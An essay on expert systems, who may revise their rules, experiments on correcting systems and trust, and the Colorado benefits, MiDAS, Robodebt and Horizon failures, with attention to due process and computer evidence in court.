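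MYCIN's builders gave the program a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which kept it from asking pointless questions. But when John McCarthy deliberately told it that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, MYCIN accepted the answer. One more rule would have caught this error, though McCarthy could then have tried a different one.

The builders reply that a program can be useful without having all of an expert's skill. XCON, for example, could detect a missing cable in a computer order without any knowledge of why people want computers. Bobrow and colleagues wanted to replace unrealistic expectations of expert systems with guidelines for choosing suitable tasks. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends narrow problems with a limited vocabulary that are still hard enough that people already look for help with them.

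The history of computer chess also supports the builders. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole in a way that nobody can fully explain, and predicted that no computer would beat them. Computers won by calculating further ahead, without learning to see the board as grandmasters do. Collins accepts that the prediction was wrong but thinks it was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

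But in their reply, the builders conceded part of Collins's argument. They said that MYCIN assumed a cooperative and knowledgeable user, and that they knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance. How far anyone should trust such a program therefore depends on who is using it. The same rules might be safe for a doctor, who would notice an impossible answer, but unsafe for a clerk who copies the wrong line from a form. A test with only specialist users would not reveal this difference.

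Collins thinks language models have changed the debate, because they can pick up new rules from a changing society without someone having to write them down. He objects that they have had no childhood in which to acquire a moral understanding of truth and lies. This differs from his objection to expert systems, but adding or correcting rules would not answer either one.

### Showing users where the rules stop

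If users have to supply what the rules leave out, it would help them to know where the gaps are. *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains* (Whitley, 1990), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, describes a program designed to show them. A semi-formal domain is a subject that people can partly reduce to rules but that also depends on experience and interpretation. Whitley's program, PESYS, was an expert system shell, an inference engine that other people can supply with rules. One of its applications helped people file tax returns.

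Suppose a tax program asks, "Do you work from home?" (an invented question). The user answers email at the kitchen table two evenings a week and isn't sure whether this counts. PESYS offered several kinds of help:

- The user could answer "unknown" instead of guessing.
- A prompt could display more information about what the question meant.
- Linked documents, much like today's web pages, let the user move from a term to related ideas and compare different interpretations of it.
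- A "why-not" justification dealt with a conclusion that the program had not reached, such as a tax allowance the user had expected. MYCIN had found such questions particularly hard.
- A "what-if" command let the user change an answer and see what difference it made.

The last of these is especially useful. If the tax is the same whether the user answers yes or no, the doubt doesn't matter. If it changes by £400, the result depends on an interpretation, and the user can ask an accountant about that one question.

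This partly answers Nicholls, who feared that showing a program's reasoning to people who can't evaluate it would only make the program look more correct. A user who can't judge a chain of rules can still see that changing one doubtful answer changes the result.

However, a user who confidently misunderstands the question has no reason to open the prompt or try another answer. Whitley recognized that noticing confusion is itself a problem. The explanatory documents also need maintenance, because a tax program with updated rules and last year's explanations could mislead its most careful users.

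### Who may change a rule

A user who finds that a rule doesn't fit her case may have no authority to change it. In the systems described so far, different people had that authority. A pathologist wrote the rules for PEIRS, a "czar" kept MYCIN's rules consistent, engineers maintained XCON, and a committee discussed the rules for heating and cooling equipment.

Giving one expert control of the rules keeps them coherent but also builds in that person's standards. One LabWizard expert wrote nine times as many rules as another in the same specialty, so the choice of expert can matter a lot. A committee relies less on any one person but takes longer. An engineer is more likely than the expert to foresee that a change will affect the order in which rules run, but usually can't tell whether the change is medically sound.

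People who use an expert system every day are often the first to see it fail. In *Social and Cognitive Processes in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gaines argues that acquiring knowledge is a continuous part of skilled work, not a separate activity that comes before it. He recommends monitoring the quality of an expert system's advice and connecting the system's use more closely with the way people develop expertise. This favors letting users help revise the rules. However, a busy doctor might switch off a correct alert because it is annoying.

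A patient or benefit claimant affected by a decision may be the only one who knows that a record is wrong or that a rule overlooks something about her circumstances. She also has an interest in the outcome, which is a good reason not to let her edit the rule, but her objection still deserves attention. It therefore makes sense to let many people propose corrections, require a named expert to accept or reject each one with reasons, and have an engineer test accepted corrections before they take effect.

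Such a procedure must still handle disagreement between experts. MYCIN's builders hoped that writing rules might help specialists reach a consensus, but certainty factors made some disagreements harder to understand. The builders eventually realized that these numbers combined how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated.

Suppose two specialists agree on how strongly a finding points to Streptococcus, but one is more worried about missing the infection and gives the rule a factor of 0.3, while the other gives it 0.1. The average, 0.2, does not exceed MYCIN's threshold, so if no other rule applies, it has the same effect as the second specialist's number.

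Better patient data could settle a disagreement over how likely the infection is, but not one over how much unnecessary treatment people should accept to avoid missing one case. Specialists have no special authority on the second question. Storing likelihood and danger separately would at least have shown which of the two the specialists disagreed about. The builders decided against it because their experts were unwilling or unable to give such precise numbers.

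### Security experts and rules drafted by a machine

Language models can now draft rules, which leaves people to review them. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) stud	ied this in network security, where intrusion detection systems compare traffic with rules that describe signs of an attack. Security teams struggle to write these rules fast enough to keep up with new threats.

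The researchers built a tool that gave language models information about a network and its known weaknesses, prompted them to write rules, and returned any rule with invalid syntax for correction. They invited 137 people to evaluate the results, received 17 responses and analyzed those of ten experts. Four of the ten had about a year of experience with intrusion detection.

The rules the experts judged had passed the syntax check, but many did not make sense. One was supposed to detect attacks on a remote login service but looked for file-sharing traffic. Another watched port 22 when the service it was protecting used port 2222. The experts judged only 37.5% of the rules favorably. When they rejected a rule, they rated the effort needed to repair it at 4.25 out of 5 on average. One expert thought an engineer would have to research the weakness from scratch before repairing the rule.

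The experts nevertheless found parts of the tool useful. They gave 3.7 out of 5 to a feature that found example attack code and 3.6 to one that tested rules. Several had used language models in their own work to check syntax or explain existing rules. The experts rated the need for human involvement at 4.3, but their trust in a system that would write and deploy rules by itself averaged 2.0, with 70% rating it 2 or lower.

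The 70% is seven of ten respondents. With a random sample of ten security experts, the true share could still be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. These respondents were instead the few who agreed to take part, and several were academics. The models were open ones from early 2025 or before, and stronger models may write better rules.

Still, the experts' distrust seems warranted, because they gave their ratings after examining the tool's rules and finding most of them unfit to use. The doctors in the 1980 survey, by contrast, were mostly giving opinions about programs they had never tried.

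Di Filippo and colleagues also asked who would be responsible if an expert approved a rule that then missed an attack. Most respondents named the human reviewer, but reviewers were not equally good at the job. The four most experienced gave unfavorable verdicts in 11 of 16 judgments, with high confidence, while less experienced participants had more trouble finding faults as the networks became larger. Human oversight may therefore give a company little protection if it assigns the reviews to a beginner.

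A preference for human review also does not show how carefully people will do it. An expert who insists on checking every rule may read the first ten closely and approve the next 200 at a glance. Pathologists using LabWizard eventually let most reports go out unread, but they did this deliberately and only for kinds of comment with a good record. A security team could measure how carefully it reviews by mixing a few rules with known faults into the drafts and counting how many of the faulty rules its reviewers approve.

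## Experiments on correction and trust

The security experts had little trust in machine-written rules, but one of them might still approve some without reading them when busy. Stated trust is what people say about a system when asked, and reliance is what they do with its advice, such as how often they follow it. We can't judge from either whether the trust is warranted, because that depends on how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

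Suppose an expert system advises three people on the same 100 cases and is right on 80 of them (the figures are invented):

| User | Answers overridden | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 15 | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Cara | 15 | 3 | 12 | 71 |

Ana relies on the system most, but Ben gets the best results, so more acceptance is not always better. Ben and Cara both accept 85% of the advice, so an experiment that counted only how often people followed the system would give them the same score, even though Ben's trust is much better matched to the system than Cara's.

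### Adjusting a forecast

People often abandon a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeats one suggested reason, that people want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for an algorithm's errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could correct it.

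Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a standardized math test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model was available, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Participants earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

In the first study, 288 people came to a university laboratory. Most had to decide in advance whether to use the model or rely entirely on their own forecasts. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it. The share rose to 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and to 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

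The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model. With a limit of 10, 5 or 2 points, the figures were 71%, 71% and 68%, which are too close to tell apart. The model's average error was 17.5 points, so even someone who adjusted every forecast by the full 2 points in the right direction could reduce it only to 15.5.

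In the third study, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. The researchers assigned a method for the first round and let people choose for the second. Those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied, and 30% of them then chose to use it with no changes at all, compared with 12% of those who had been stuck with its forecasts. The average errors in the second round were:

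| Method chosen | Average error, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. People chose their own methods in this round, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But unlimited adjustment also did worse than the model alone in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods. Letting people adjust the model was useful because it persuaded them to use a model that was better than they were, but their corrections did not measurably improve it. Dietvorst and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile.

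The extra reliance was warranted only because the model was good. Permission to move a forecast by two points is no evidence that the forecast is good, and it might make a poor model more attractive too. The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a supplementary study, the option to adjust raised the share of people willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share willing to use a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%.

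Revising a rule also differs from adjusting a forecast because it changes how the system will treat later cases. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the main finding and then let people influence the algorithm's design instead of its results, which did much less to overcome their aversion. Perhaps this is because people who change a result can see at once that they got what they wanted, while those who change the design have to wait. Letting experts revise rules may therefore not increase reliance as much as letting people adjust forecasts did.

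### Watching a system improve

People who take no part in revising a system can still notice that it is getting better. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) studied this with 452 people online in *Watch Me Improve*. Each person imagined managing a call center and forecast the number of calls on a given day from six facts, such as the day of the week and whether a promotion was running. They practiced for eight rounds, learning the true number each time, and then made a ninth forecast that determined their bonus.

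In the ninth round, participants made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved toward the advice. Someone who started at 5,000 calls, received advice of 6,000 and settled on 5,600 had given the advice a weight of 60%. Some participants thought the adviser was a human expert, while others thought it was prediction software. The average weights were:

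| What participants had seen of the adviser | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight forecasts, with no improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight forecasts that got steadily better | 54.9% | 63.6% |

The software lost almost half its influence when participants saw it make errors, and regained much of it when they saw it improve. Both differences are statistically significant, but the differences between the software and the human expert are less certain.

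The improving software's error fell from 12% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. The other version also finished at 4.5% but had been fairly accurate throughout, so its average error was lower (5.5%, compared with 6.3%). Participants who went by the average should have given more weight to the version that didn't improve, while those who expected the trend to continue had a reason to favor the improving one.

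In a pretest, another 248 people attempted a similar task without an adviser. Their average error was 5.5%, the same as that of the software that did not improve. When two forecasters are equally accurate and neither is biased, the best combination gives each half the weight. By that rough standard, the 74.6% weight people gave the software before they had evidence of how good it was was much too high, and the 39.9% they gave it after seeing its errors was somewhat too low. The drop may therefore have made their reliance more warranted on average, although researchers usually treat such a drop as a problem to cure. These weights are averages across people who differed, and some may have ignored the advice completely.

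### Correcting the reasons for an answer

An experiment by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, came closer to revising rules. They built EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages about hockey and baseball by the words in them. It had learned from ten messages and had 1,185 more to sort. The 77 participants, none of whom had more than introductory programming experience, spent 30 minutes trying to make it as accurate as possible.

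Thirty-seven of the participants could teach the program only by putting messages in the right folder. The other 40 could also see which words led to each prediction, add or remove words, and drag a bar to change how strongly a word counted toward hockey or baseball. Dragging a bar is a little like changing the certainty factor in a MYCIN rule, because it affects every message that contains the word.

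The participants who could correct the reasons understood the program better afterward, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test, compared with 10.4 for the others. Their versions of the program were also more accurate, averaging 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed and wrongly included messages lower the score. They reached this accuracy after labeling 47 messages each, while the others labeled 182.

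But EluciDebug used only a short list of words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labeled messages, the group that had only labeled messages scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Correcting the reasons therefore worked better when examples were scarce, while labeling alone worked better when people could supply many examples and the program could use every word.

Even with the explanations, people poorly understood one part of the program. It considered the number of messages already in each folder as well as the words in a message. Although the screen showed that the number mattered, participants who saw the explanations averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it. A person can edit the part of a system she understands without realizing that another part also affects the answer.

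Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how helpful the program was but did not measure trust. Participants who could correct the program's reasons rated it 4.8 out of 6, and the others rated it 4.3. To test understanding, they asked participants to explain how the program would classify 12 new messages. Being able to do this is useful for deciding when to rely on a system, but nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject an answer.

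### When corrections lower trust

Asking people for corrections can also make them think less of a system. In an online study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group only marked each picture as right or wrong. The other also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

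The researchers simulated the system by drawing all the boxes beforehand. It made 18 errors for each participant, but its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

The people who repaired errors trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effects were small, with repairing errors accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates. Participants could tell whether the system was improving or getting worse, but this had no detectable effect on their stated trust. Improvement did affect people's behavior in the call center experiment. Stated trust and reliance may therefore respond differently to improvement, but the tasks were also very different.

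Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people lost trust because repairing errors made them remember the errors more vividly. Noticing the errors can't alone explain the result, because both groups had to judge every picture and the researchers excluded anyone who did this badly. The cause would have to be the extra time and effort spent on each error, but annoyance at the extra work would explain the result equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a third group put the same effort into the correct pictures, for example by redrawing boxes that were already right. If that group also lost trust, the cause would be the work rather than the memory of errors.

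In the 2020 study, only the people who repaired errors thought the system was learning from them, so disappointment could have lowered their trust. A follow-up by the same team, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), varied error repair and the belief that the system was learning separately among 107 people, all of whom saw a system that was right 80% of the time. The belief made no detectable difference. People who repaired errors were more likely to think the system had become worse, but their trust ratings were not significantly lower than those of the others.

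The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that feedback lowered trust. The evidence for this drop therefore comes mainly from the 2020 study. The follow-up is not an independent replication because it reused some of the earlier participants' data.

Two further experiments in the 2026 paper, with 144 people online and 94 computer science students, found no significant fall in trust. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected its answers, and some also chose a better list of words. Trust did not differ significantly among the three groups. Participants in all three tended to think the program became more accurate, although it was right 80% of the time throughout.

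Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the kind of correction matters. A face is either in the box or not, so fixing a box feels like fixing a machine's mistake. The choice of the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the program one's own judgment. If this is right, a pathologist who corrects a plainly wrong diagnosis may lose some trust in an expert system, while one who improves the wording of a comment may not. But the textbook program also displayed its reasons and the face detector did not, so the experiments don't establish which difference explains the results.

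It is also unclear whether the participants who repaired boxes had trust that matched the system's performance less closely. The researchers report that these participants underestimated its accuracy, which suggests that they did. But stated trust cannot be checked in the same way, because nobody can say whether a system that makes 18 errors in 90 pictures deserves a 4 or a 5 out of 7. Participants also did not need to rely on the system, since they could see the faces themselves.

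### Explanations without a way to act on them

Doctors in the 1980 survey wanted explanations more than anything else, but an explanation can expose faults that the user cannot fix. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a program had sorted into hockey and baseball, then decided whether they would use the program to sort their boss's inbox. Half of them saw the three words that had most influenced each answer. Some could give no feedback, some could correct the program's answers, and some could suggest three better words.

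The first experiment, with 178 people, used a weak program that got 5 of the 20 emails wrong. Explanations lowered trust, and being able to give feedback raised it. Of the people who saw explanations but could not give feedback, 73% agreed that they would find the program frustrating, compared with 23% of those who could suggest words and saw no explanations.

The second experiment gave another 180 people a stronger program that got only 2 emails wrong. Average trust was 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the weak program. Neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect alone. But among people who saw no explanations, those who had to suggest words trusted the program less than those who gave no feedback, whereas feedback had raised trust in the weak program.

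The explanations may have made participants' trust more warranted. They lowered trust in the weak program, which often chose irrelevant words, but had no clear overall effect on trust in the good one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two programs appeared in separate experiments and nobody tested whether participants could tell which emails a program would get wrong.

The higher trust among people who gave feedback on the weak program is harder to judge. The program did not learn during the session, but participants expected it to use their feedback afterward. The researchers later applied the suggested words, which raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2% on average, so people who trusted the program because they expected it to improve were partly right. However, compared with people who gave no feedback, those who suggested words trusted the weak program more but rated it as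 less accurate. Their stated trust may have partly reflected hope that the next version would be better.

Of the 60 participants who could give the weak program no feedback, 53% thought it would correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong, though they had no reason to expect improvement. Some said that such programs learn from their mistakes. This belief could increase trust even in a system that never changes, because its users may assume that someone or something is correcting it.

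### Short sessions and long-lived rules

Participants, who were students or paid online workers, spent between about 11 and 30 minutes on most of these tasks, too short a time for a correction to go out of date. The laboratory that used LabWizard added rules for 29 months, and the pathologists who wrote them were professionally responsible for the reports. Long experience might teach such an expert exactly where the rules are weak, or it might make her overconfident in a system that she had largely written herself, and half-hour experiments can't show which is more likely.

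Expertise may also change the value of a correction. The forecasters in Dietvorst's studies had no information that the model lacked, so they had little chance of improving its forecasts. A pathologist, by contrast, may know that a sample sat in a hot van all afternoon when the expert system has no record of it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments can help when people have such knowledge, and they call for research with professional forecasters.

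Several experiments also deliberately removed the main benefit of revision. If a system learns from people's corrections, any increase in trust might come from being allowed to correct it or from the better answers that follow. Honeycutt and colleagues separated the two by only pretending that the system was learning. This is good experimental design, but it meant that corrections could not increase trust by improving the system. They also note that participants had to give feedback on every item, whereas most real users give it only when they want to.

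Language models raise a further difficulty because, unlike the forecasting formulas and simple classifiers in these experiments, they can reply to a correction in words. A reply that thanks the user and agrees may increase her trust even if the correction was wrong or will not affect the next case.

None of the experiments let a person challenge a decision about herself. The closest evidence Honeycutt and colleagues cite is from older studies of human decision-makers, in which people trusted a leader or procedure more when they had a say, but less if they were ignored. Someone contesting the refusal of a benefit differs from someone adjusting a forecast because she wants a particular outcome and another person decides whether she gets it. An experiment on contesting should therefore measure both how people feel about the procedure and whether challenges overturn wrong decisions more often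 than right ones.

A trial of revisable rules could start laboratories on the same expert system and randomly assign each to one of three groups. Pathologists would correct the rules themselves in the first group, a central team would correct them in the second, and the rules would stay fixed in the third. After a year or two, independent experts would judge a sample of the program's original comments without knowing which laboratory each came from. The researchers could then count how often pathologists in each group had accepted correct comments and changed wrong ones, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cara. The software already records which comments pathologists accept unchanged, so the main additional expense would be the independent judgments.

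## Public decisions made by systems that people could not challenge

In most of the trust experiments, people could correct a program's answer themselves, but someone who has lost a benefit or faces a fraud charge has to persuade an official or a judge to correct it. In four well-documented public failures, the people affected had little practical chance to challenge the program's data, rules or values, although Boden argued that people can challenge these in any program.

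Only some of the four systems made decisions by applying rules. Colorado's benefits system did, and it comes closest to an expert system, though its rules were supposed to come from legislation rather than a specialist's experience. Michigan's MiDAS also applied rules, to decide who had committed unemployment fraud. Australia's Robodebt mostly applied a single formula. Horizon was accounting software used by British post offices. Its accounts showed money missing from a branch, and people then decided whom to prosecute.

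### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

Colorado introduced one computer system for Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and other benefits in September 2004, after trying it in a few counties for only 20 days. Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, investigated what followed. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. She relied on the state's own notes about corrections, so the figure probably leaves out mistakes that nobody had found. Some of the rules did the following:

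- They imposed income and asset limits on Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer, although neither federal nor state law allowed such limits.
- They refused Medicaid to pregnant women for not being "in an approved facility".
- They stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, which Colorado law prohibited.
- They gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

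The last mistake favored claimants, so the errors were not simply a hidden way of cutting spending. The system made as many as 11,000 errors a month, or at most about 340,000 over 31 months. This fits Citron's total of hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

County caseworkers reviewed the results before they became final. Citron thinks this did little good, because people tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit called automation bias. But some caseworkers clearly noticed mistakes. They could not change the rules, so they entered false information to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. To take an invented example, a caseworker might have recorded a cancer patient's income as zero to get her past the illegal limit. That false income would stay in her file even after someone corrected the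 rule.

Corrections were slow. The Denver Post reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not fix the rule until March 2007. Much of the pressure for corrections came from newspaper reports, a class action for claimants and a federal demand for more than $10 million in overpaid food stamps. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado repaid $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps.

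The state still uses the system, and updating it is expensive. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts payments to the contractor Deloitte at $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018. The center brought the class action, so it is not neutral, but its figures come from the contracts. The money pays for changes to the rules but gives claimants no say in which rules change.

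### Programmers who change the law

Most arguments for revisable rules assume that the danger lies in leaving a bad rule in place. Citron warns of the opposite danger, that someone will change a good rule without anybody noticing. An American agency that makes a general rule usually has to publish a draft and invite comments. One that decides an individual's case has to give her notice and a hearing. Citron argues that automation can defeat both protections:

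1. Legislators or an agency adopt a rule in public.
2. A programmer turns its words into exact conditions and sometimes changes the meaning.
3. The program applies the programmer's version to every claimant.
4. Claimants, officials and judges see the results but not the programmer's version, so they cannot object to it.

The programmer's version is then the law in practice, though nobody with authority adopted it.

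Federal food stamp rules give homeless people advantages such as income deductions. Colorado's system asked applicants, "Are you a beggar?" Many homeless people do not beg, so the question could not reliably identify the people the law meant to help. Citron requested the state's rule tables and the notes behind them, but received only the lists of corrections. She could not find out whether a programmer or an official had come up with the question.

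Citron treats the question about begging differently from the rule about cancer patients. In the cancer case, the law was clear and the code was wrong, so the state only had to fix the code. The question about begging was arguably a new policy, and the public should have had a chance to comment on it before anyone automated it. Coding errors and new policies can be hard to tell apart because every translation into code involves some interpretation, and Citron accepts that an agency cannot consult the public on each one.

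Ryan Calo and Citron later wrote, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), that wrong rules got into benefits systems mostly through mistakes or inattention. This suggests that the programmers weren't acting in bad faith, but it doesn't help the claimants. It also means that making rules easy to edit is riskier in a benefits office than in a laboratory, because a pathologist who adds a rule is working in her own specialty, while a programmer who adds one to a benefits system may change what thousands of people are legally owed.

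Newer systems may not even contain a programmer's translation of the statute. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, mention a state agency that claimed its AI system had taught itself all the state's eligibility rules. Unless someone wrote those rules down, people cannot compare them with the statute.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let the system decide many cases without active human oversight. When a claimant's records conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and could rule that the claimant had committed fraud if no answer arrived in time. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits.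 Claimants could have to repay the disputed amount plus a penalty of four times that amount.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them found it wrong 93% of the time. That rate applies to cases the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 cases, most of which had involved staff. Even among these, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, though the two groups of cases could also have differed in difficulty.

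The system's rules and data were both faulty. Treating silence as evidence of fraud was a bad rule because a person who never saw the questionnaire could not answer it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records indicating that a major fault in importing data often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. The article reports that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused.

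People could appeal, but according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had given inadequate notice in 2014, which kept many people from appealing in time. Only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 92% of all the findings were wrong. Still, Michigan kept using its rules even though losing nine in ten appeals gave the agency good reason to review them.

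The state faced pressure to act from journalists, auditors, a member of Congress and a federal lawsuit. In the fall of 2015, the agency said that employees would start checking the program's findings (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). It was still reviewing old cases in May 2017. Michigan's Supreme Court did not decide until 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that claimants could sue the state for damages.

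MiDAS later had a different problem because it lacked rules that the agency needed. A 2020 federal law created new unemployment benefits for the pandemic, some for people who had never qualified before. In its response to an audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that nobody had programmed MiDAS to handle several kinds of fraud specific to these benefits, such as false documents about eligibility. Software that was easier to update could have helped.

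### Robodebt's unlawful average

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had employers' figures for the whole year. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government divided the annual figure into equal fortnightly amounts and compared these with what people had reported. If the average was higher, it could demand that they repay some of their benefits.

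Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports no income. The formula divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns her an income of A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then calculates a debt for benefits she was fully entitled to.

Both the tax figure and her reports are accurate, and the program divides correctly. The mistake is using an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. People could avoid the debt by producing payslips, sometimes from years earlier, so in practice they had to prove they owed nothing. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* reports that the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week at the peak in 2017, without explaining how it had calculated the debts.

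The same page lists A$1.7 billion in debts against 453,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The higher count comes from a political opponent of the government that ran the scheme, and neither source explains the difference. According to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, the government lost A$565 million on it after refunds and other costs.

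Departmental lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because averages could not prove them. An appeal would have risked a ruling that applied to everyone. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the formula. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most people with the same kind of debt never learned that others had won.

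Robodebt started in 2015, and it took about five years to correct. The Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020. The Royal Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports.

### Horizon and the missing money

Subpostmasters run local post offices in Britain as self-employed contractors. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make it up, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

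Some of the shortfalls came from software errors. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 to another branch. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her accounts wrong by £24,000.

The Law Gazette counts more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 convictions. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what had happened to them.

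Subpostmasters complained for years. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that Williams concluded senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. In an apology published by the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that it had not listened to postmasters.

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants who took the Post Office to the High Court. The court ruled in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and often had. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed an act quashing hundreds more in 2024, 25 years after the first branches began using Horizon.

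The High Court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. Such access can be useful for repairing errors, but it also meant that someone other than the subpostmaster might have made an entry in the accounts. Citron described a similar danger in benefits systems, although the unseen changes there affected rules instead of evidence.

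### Why courts believed the computer

A change in English evidence law made Horizon's accounts harder to dispute. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. The Post Office had complained that sound prosecutions could fail on these technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so.

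Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Expert Witness Institute, a defendant who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden of proof to whoever relies on the evidence. But she first needs some sign of a fault. In Horizon's case, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, so a subpostmaster who knew only that her accounts did not balance had little evidence to show a court.

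Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the subpostmasters' convictions. Courts had demanded little proof under it. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. The New Law Journal reports the Ministry of Justice's view that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. An organization willing to withhold error reports might also have signed a statement that its computers worked. Still, the old rule would have given the defense a reason to ask about Horizon before proving anything, and a false statement would have put whoever signed it at legal risk.

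The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on reform. Reform is difficult because most prosecutions now involve some digital evidence. To avoid needing an expert to certify a phone every time a court reads a text message, the ministry proposed that any change apply only to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and not to what a device merely records.

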